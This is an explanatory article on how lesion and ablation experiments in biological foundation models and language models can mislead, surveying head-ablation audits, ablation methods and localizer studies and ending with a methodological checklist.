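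The journal version adds a more informative lesion in scGPT. Kendiukhov zeroed 20 of the model's 96 heads as it ran and measured how well the resulting attention recovered TRRUST links. Removing the 20 best-matching heads lowered the score by 0.039 in immune tissue, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Removing 20 random heads lowered it by 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067 on average, with wide variation between draws. The best-matching heads were no more important than others. Kendiukhov describes this as the same null result as in Geneformer, but here the lesions did affect the score, which fell noticeably in both conditions. As before, the score measured the quality of an attention map, not the quality of the model's predictions.

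### Whether the models have learned regulation at all

The evidence against reading attention as regulation comes from the gene-silencing experiments, and it does not depend on the ablations.

The models may have learned about gene regulation but stored that information outside their attention weights. In an essay on the work, *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov leaves this open but leans towards the view that current models have not learned regulation. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) looked for regulatory knowledge in the running sums of both models, using a method that splits a model's activations into simpler features. Many features matched known pathways or groups of genes that are active together, but few responded to gene silencing in a way specific to the silenced gene.

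Tests of the models' predictions are also discouraging. The essay cites a comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues in which none of five large models beat simple linear methods at predicting the effect of disturbing a gene. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* likewise found that a model with attention between genes did no better on this task than simpler models without it. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a model built on scGPT learned from simulated cells whose regulatory network was fully known. It could distinguish the effects of different disturbances, but its average error over all genes was larger than the error from always predicting the mean of the disturbed cells.

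Neither Geneformer's nor scGPT's developers appear to have published a reply to Kendiukhov. Geneformer's developers did use the model to identify a transcription factor that nobody had linked to heart muscle cells, then confirmed its role in an experiment on such cells. But the prediction came from altering genes in the model's input, not from reading its attention weights, so the result is stronger evidence for the model than for attention maps.

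Attention might be a better guide in models that learn from interventions. *Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) describes a model trained on 60,505 K562 cells in which CRISPR interference had targeted 447 places in the genome. These data show what changes when part of the genome is silenced, which data from unperturbed cells do not. The paper reports that the model's attention maps recover known regulatory elements and a network of genes that regulate one another, although the model was not trained on either. Geneformer's attention also recovers known links to some extent, so these maps need the same comparison with variance and average expression. To test links that no database contains, biologists would have to silence genes that were not silenced in the training data.

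## How a removal experiment can mislead

Several of Kendiukhov's lesions probably left the score unchanged because Geneformer had already computed the attention weights the score was based on. A lesion can also remove something other than the intended unit, or disturb a network so badly that almost any unit looks important. Two studies of language models illustrate most of these errors. One is an audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small, and the other uses a method from brain imaging to find units that handle language.

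### Removing a slice of every head

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, an audit by Juli Huang (2026), started from a fault in existing code. The code was supposed to silence one attention head at a time, but it acted at the wrong point in the layer.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per position. The layer joins these into a row of 768 and multiplies the row by the output projection. Zeroing numbers 193 to 256 before this multiplication silences the fourth head. The faulty code zeroed output channels 193 to 256 after the multiplication, when each channel already combined contributions from all 12 heads.

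Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, *a* and *b*, and the projection turns these into *a* + 2*b* and 3*a* − *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the layer outputs 3 and 2. Removing the first head leaves 2 and −1. Zeroing the first output channel instead leaves 0 and 2. This deletes part of the second head's contribution and keeps most of the first's.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how far ablation by each method lowered the log-probability of the right word. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Two random lists of five would also have no head in common 84% of the time, so the faulty code identified the important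 heads about as well as random choice would. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no head.

The fault would not have been visible in the results, because zeroing any slice changes the predictions and so produces a ranking. Huang's corrected code includes tests that check directly whether it zeroes the requested head's numbers and no others.

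### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small chose the right fourth word in 99.5% of the copying examples. On simple sums, which Huang used as a comparison task, it got every answer wrong. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of damage on both tasks.

On the copying task, the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, or a probability of 0.44. A lesion that lowers the log-probability by 0.41 nats cuts the probability by a third, to 0.29. The word may still be the model's first choice, in which case accuracy stays the same.

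A floor effect causes a worse error. If accuracy on sums is already zero, no lesion can lower it, so every lesion appears to spare arithmetic, and any head that affects copying looks specific to copying. Huang therefore used log-probability to measure both tasks. The correct sums had an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700, which leaves room for a further drop.

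This only partly fixes the problem with using sums as a comparison task. If a model can't add, a lesion can't damage its ability to add, so a change in the log-probability of the right sum probably reflects something more general, such as how likely the model is to write a number after an equals sign. A task the model does fairly well would be a better comparison.

### Held-out examples and matched controls

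If an experimenter ablates 144 heads and reports the five largest effects, some of them will be large partly by luck. Huang chose the heads on 100 copying examples and measured their effects on another 100. The rankings of all the heads on the two sets had a correlation of 0.974, so luck played little part. Both sets use the same template, though, so the agreement doesn't show that these heads matter to copying in ordinary text.

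A removal experiment also needs to compare the chosen heads with other heads. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, then another 1,000 sets that replaced each chosen head with an unchosen one from the same layer. Matching by layer matters because damage to an early layer can disturb every layer after it, and four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers.

| Heads | Average effect on copying, in nats | Middle 90% of control sets |
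|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Sets matched by layer | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The *p*-value is the share of control sets that do at least as well as the chosen heads, with 1 added to both counts:

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

Here *B* is the number of control sets and *k* is the number that match or beat the chosen heads. None did, so *p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 control sets.

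Huang computed these controls without running the model again, by averaging the single-head effects that the experiment had already measured. Because those effects came from removing one head at a time, the comparison can't detect self-repair among the chosen heads. Detecting it would require removing them together.

### Whether the heads serve the task

A head that matters for one task may matter for every task. Huang tested for this by subtracting the chosen heads' average effect on sums from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 nats for random sets of heads (*p* = 0.078). The chosen heads' average effect on sums was 0.273 nats, about two thirds of their effect on copying.

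Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, after committing in advance to report the result. The chosen heads still clearly beat both kinds of control on copying, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and *p* rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats, with a *p* of 0.001, so specificity held up in only one of the two models.

The position of the heads in GPT-2 small also counts against a special role in copying. Three of the five are in the first layer, which can't contain induction heads because an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. These heads may help the model process text in general. Katz and colleagues could test specificity more cleanly in monkeys by moving the pattern to a part of the visual field that the lesion had spared.

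### States the network never met in training

Huang used zero ablation throughout and acknowledges that some of the effects may come from the unfamiliar state that zeroing creates. The problem is general, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* A model's activations are seldom zero, so when performance drops after zeroing, the experimenter can't tell whether the drop came from losing the unit or from giving later layers input unlike anything in training.

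A short calculation shows how much of a zero ablation may have nothing to do with the text. Let *z* be a head's output and *μ* its average. The average squared size of the change that zeroing makes is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|z - \mu\|^2$$

Zeroing a head's output removes both its constant part and the part that varies with the text, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Suppose the output in one direction is always 4 or 6, equally often. Zeroing it produces a mean squared change of 26, of which 25, or 96%, comes from losing the constant 5. Later layers were trained with that constant present. Zeroing shifts their input by an average of five times the output's standard deviation, which could hurt performance even if the difference between 4 and 6 doesn't affect what they compute.

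In a 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the two methods identified different heads. The experimenter split the activations of one layer into simpler features and found one that responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. To see which head in that layer drives the feature, they ablated the heads one at a time and measured the change in the feature's strength.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
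|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Zero ablation points to head 3 as the source of the feature. Mean ablation doesn't support this, and its largest effect comes from head 2, whose removal strengthens the feature. The methods may disagree because the feature needs the constant part of head 3's output but gets no information about repetition from that head. Head 3 would then be permissive, in the terms that Otchy and colleagues used for songbirds. The mean-ablation result doesn't rule out that some head drives the feature, since several heads might each be enough. The two methods agreed on a second feature, which weakened by about 30% under both when the experimenter ablated head 6.

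Mean ablation can also create unfamiliar states. The head that outputs only +1 or −1, for example, has a mean of 0, which it never outputs. Hanna and colleagues therefore prefer to patch in an activation from another input. But the rest of the network is still processing the original text, so the combination may never occur in normal use.

### Gentler replacements and their costs

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* offers a partial remedy. It replaces a unit's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

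$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}\,[L(a)] - \mathbb{E}\,[L]$$

Here *L* is the model's normal loss and *L*(*a*) is the loss with the unit's output fixed at *a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. Resample ablation can't either, because its loss is an average of *L*(*a*) over many constants.

Suppose the normal loss is 0.5 for the model containing the head that outputs +1 or −1. Fixing the head's output at +1 raises the loss to 1.0, and fixing it at −1 raises it to 1.2. Fixing it at 0, a value the head never outputs, disrupts the later layers and raises the loss to 3.0. Mean ablation fixes the output at 0, so it gives the head an importance of 2.5, while resampling gives 0.6. Optimal ablation gives 0.5 if no other constant produces a lower loss than +1. Most of the 2.5 therefore comes from the unfamiliar value rather than from the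 missing information.

Choosing the constant requires a separate optimisation for every unit and task, whereas zero ablation needs only a run of the altered model. The constant can also make an important head look unimportant. If most of the test answers are plural, for example, a constant that always signals "plural" will do little damage. Other parts of the model can still compensate for the missing unit.

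Causal head gating, which Andrew Nam and colleagues introduced in 2025, adjusts all the heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then trains the gates so that the model gives the right answers, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. It trains the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. If a head's gate stays open despite the pressure to close, the head helps with the task. If the gate closes despite the pressure to open, the head interferes with the task. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head makes little difference.

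Training the gates jointly can reveal combinations of heads that single removals miss. But an experimenter has to retrain them for each task, and the solution may not be unique. If either of two heads is enough for the task, training may keep one head's gate open and close the other's, and the choice between them may be random. A closed gate also sets its head's output to zero, so the method can still put the model in states that didn't occur in training.

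### Looking for a language network

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a test called a localizer. The person reads sentences and strings of made-up words in a scanner, and the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences count as the language network. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words.

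Their units were single numbers in the running sum at the end of each transformer block, of which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072. They scored each unit with a *t* statistic,

$$t = \frac{\bar{u}_s - \bar{u}_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2/240 + \sigma_n^2/240}}$$

where *ū* is the unit's average response to sentences (*s*) or non-words (*n*) and *σ* is the spread of its responses. They then ablated the units with the highest scores, up to 1% of the total, and tested ten models on three sets of language tasks. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen units, repeating this with three random sets. The table gives the average score across the tasks for five of the models.

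| Model | Intact | 0.125% of units removed, by localizer | 1% removed, by localizer | 1% removed, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

In Gemma-2B, removing only 46 units lowered the score by 24 points. After the 1% lesion, Mistral continued "The quick brown fox" almost entirely by repeating the word "fool". With random units removed instead, it completed the sentence normally.

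The effect is large and appears in every model, but it doesn't show that the removed units are specific to language. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their lesioned models can't do any task presented in words, because they no longer understand the question. Since these models receive everything as text, the experiment can't show whether the lesion removed a language network or units that the model needs for everything.

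### Whether the language units are outliers

Hanna and colleagues suspect that the lesions removed outlier units. In many language models, a few activations are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing them less precisely can ruin performance. A method that looks for differences in activation tends to select units with such large values, and zeroing them would hurt performance on any task.

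The *t* statistic weakens one step of this argument, because large values alone don't get a unit selected. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a *t* of 5.5. If every value were 20 times larger, the difference would grow from 0.2 to 4, but the standard deviation would grow to 8 and *t* would still be 5.5.

An outlier could still have a high *t* because it responds consistently, and zeroing it would then do far more damage than zeroing an ordinary unit. The random control doesn't rule this out because it matches the number of units but not the size of their activations. Removing a random 0.5% of Gemma-2B's units lowered its score by less than one point, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine, perhaps because at least one of the three random sets included a critical unit. A better control would use units from the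 same layers with equally large activations.

The choice of unit also makes the lesion harsher. Zeroing a number in the running sum erases everything the earlier layers added to it, much as the faulty code in Huang's audit altered a mixture of heads.

AlKhamissi and colleagues have other evidence that the units are related to language. The units responded more strongly to sentences than to equations or computer code, and small samples of them predicted recordings from human language areas better than random units did. But this evidence is observational and doesn't show that the lesion's damage was specific to language. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues applied a localizer to 67 features of English grammar in seven models. They report that the units it found were consistent from sentence to sentence and that the models'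 performance depended on them. Narrower contrasts like these may work better than comparing sentences with gibberish.

### Social and mathematical units

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One compared hard sums with easy ones. The other looked for units for reasoning about other minds by comparing ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. When they removed the top 1% of units from each localizer, the results varied from model to model.

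The published scores show several of the problems above. Falcon-7B scored 24.8% on four-choice mathematics questions before any lesion, no better than chance, so no lesion could have lowered its score much. Removing Qwen2.5-3B's "mathematical" units lowered its score from 48.8% to 39.8%, but removing random units instead lowered it to 39.4%.

Removing the "social" units from Phi-3.5-mini cut its accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 50.7% to 17.8%, but removing random units had the same effect. Both lesions also raised its accuracy on similar questions about true beliefs, from 86.4% to more than 96%. They had probably biased the model towards naming the object's real location, rather than damaging its ability to reason about beliefs.

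Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, ran a larger test on 11 language models and five models that also read images. They compared the effects of removing the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, and 15 random sets. Removing the top units did not lower performance significantly more than removing the controls on any of six benchmarks. On a large set of mathematics questions, removing the bottom units lowered performance the most. On all three social benchmarks, removing the mathematical units lowered performance more than removing the social ones.

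The result for the bottom units is less strange than it sounds, because these units may well take part in arithmetic. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active units, but they selected those with the lowest *t*, and a strongly negative *t* means that a unit responds more to easy sums than to hard ones. Units with a *t* near zero would have been a better control. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison with random units or to the failure of the social units on social tasks.

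The social localizer also had little data. With ten stories of each kind, about 1% of units would have a *t* above 2.55 by chance, even if none distinguished the stories. The method always selects 1% of units, so it would return a full "network" even if the model had none.

### Choosing units by their estimated effect

A localizer selects units by how they respond. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected units by an estimate of what they do, and found much clearer specialisation. They used 46 tasks of four kinds and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem had a slightly altered version with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the MLP layers, they estimated the effect of swapping in its activation from the altered version:

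$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* and *a′* are the neuron's activations on the two versions, and *m* is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the altered one. Multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, ∂*m*/∂*a*, approximates the effect of patching each neuron separately, without running an experiment for each one.

The researchers then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, ablated them, and tested the model on each of the other tasks.

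| Neurons chosen for | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The main lesion swaps in activations from the altered version of the same problem, which makes it more likely that other kinds of task will show little damage. For example, two sums that differ by one digit have the same grammar, so the swap barely affects neurons that respond only to grammar. But Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation, which don't have this limitation. Outliers can't easily explain the pattern either, because removing them should damage every kind of task.

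Hanna and colleagues found a weaker division in five smaller models. For each of ten tasks, they looked for a set of connections between heads and MLP layers that could do the task alone, with activations from an altered input replacing everything else. The sets for two grammatical tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a grammatical task and a reasoning task. Even so, the connections for one grammatical task performed better on other grammatical tasks than on reasoning tasks. The two studies differed in both units and models, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

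How researchers choose which neurons to remove can even reverse a conclusion. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons specific to Chinese or to English, ablated them and measured the loss in each language. The lesions were more selective for one language when the researchers ranked the neurons by a gradient-based estimate, and for the other when they ranked them by difference in activation.

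### A necessary head may not carry the operation

Even a specific lesion effect does not establish what the unit contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tests the stronger claim that a head carries an instruction, such as "add", that would work in another prompt. An earlier version was titled *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*.

One of Quirke's cases is clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for any other kind of problem. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' outputs. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. Many researchers would conclude from this evidence that the head helps select the operation.

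Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which could be mistaken for a successful transfer of the operation, but it rose by 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The copied output evidently carried general information from its prompt rather than the operation itself. Quirke examined eight heads or sets of heads across three models, all of which had passed every earlier test, and none passed this one.

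A failed transfer doesn't prove that the head lacks the information. Quirke checked the method with a function vector, which raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 in a prompt that left the task open. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The failed transfers also had to override an explicit instruction, so they may have failed partly because that is hard to do. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

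### A checklist for removal experiments

1. Test what the code removes. The faulty code in Huang's audit altered a mixture of heads and ranked them no better than chance.
2. Check that the lesion can affect the measurement. Several of Kendiukhov's lesions probably came too late to change the score.
3. Use a graded measure and tasks the model can do. Falcon-7B was at chance on mathematics before any lesion.
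4. Choose units on one set of examples, measure them on another, and repeat with more data. The specificity of Huang's heads shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats in the larger run.
5. Match the controls for layer and size of activation as well as number. The random units in the language-network study leave the outlier explanation open.
6. Measure other abilities too. Removing "mathematical" units damaged social reasoning more than removing "social" ones did.
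7. Try more than one replacement. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing head 3 weakened a feature by 57%, but mean ablation did not weaken it at all.
8. Test any claim about what a unit carries by moving it to another prompt, with controls. The clock-arithmetic head was necessary, but copying its output did not transfer the operation.
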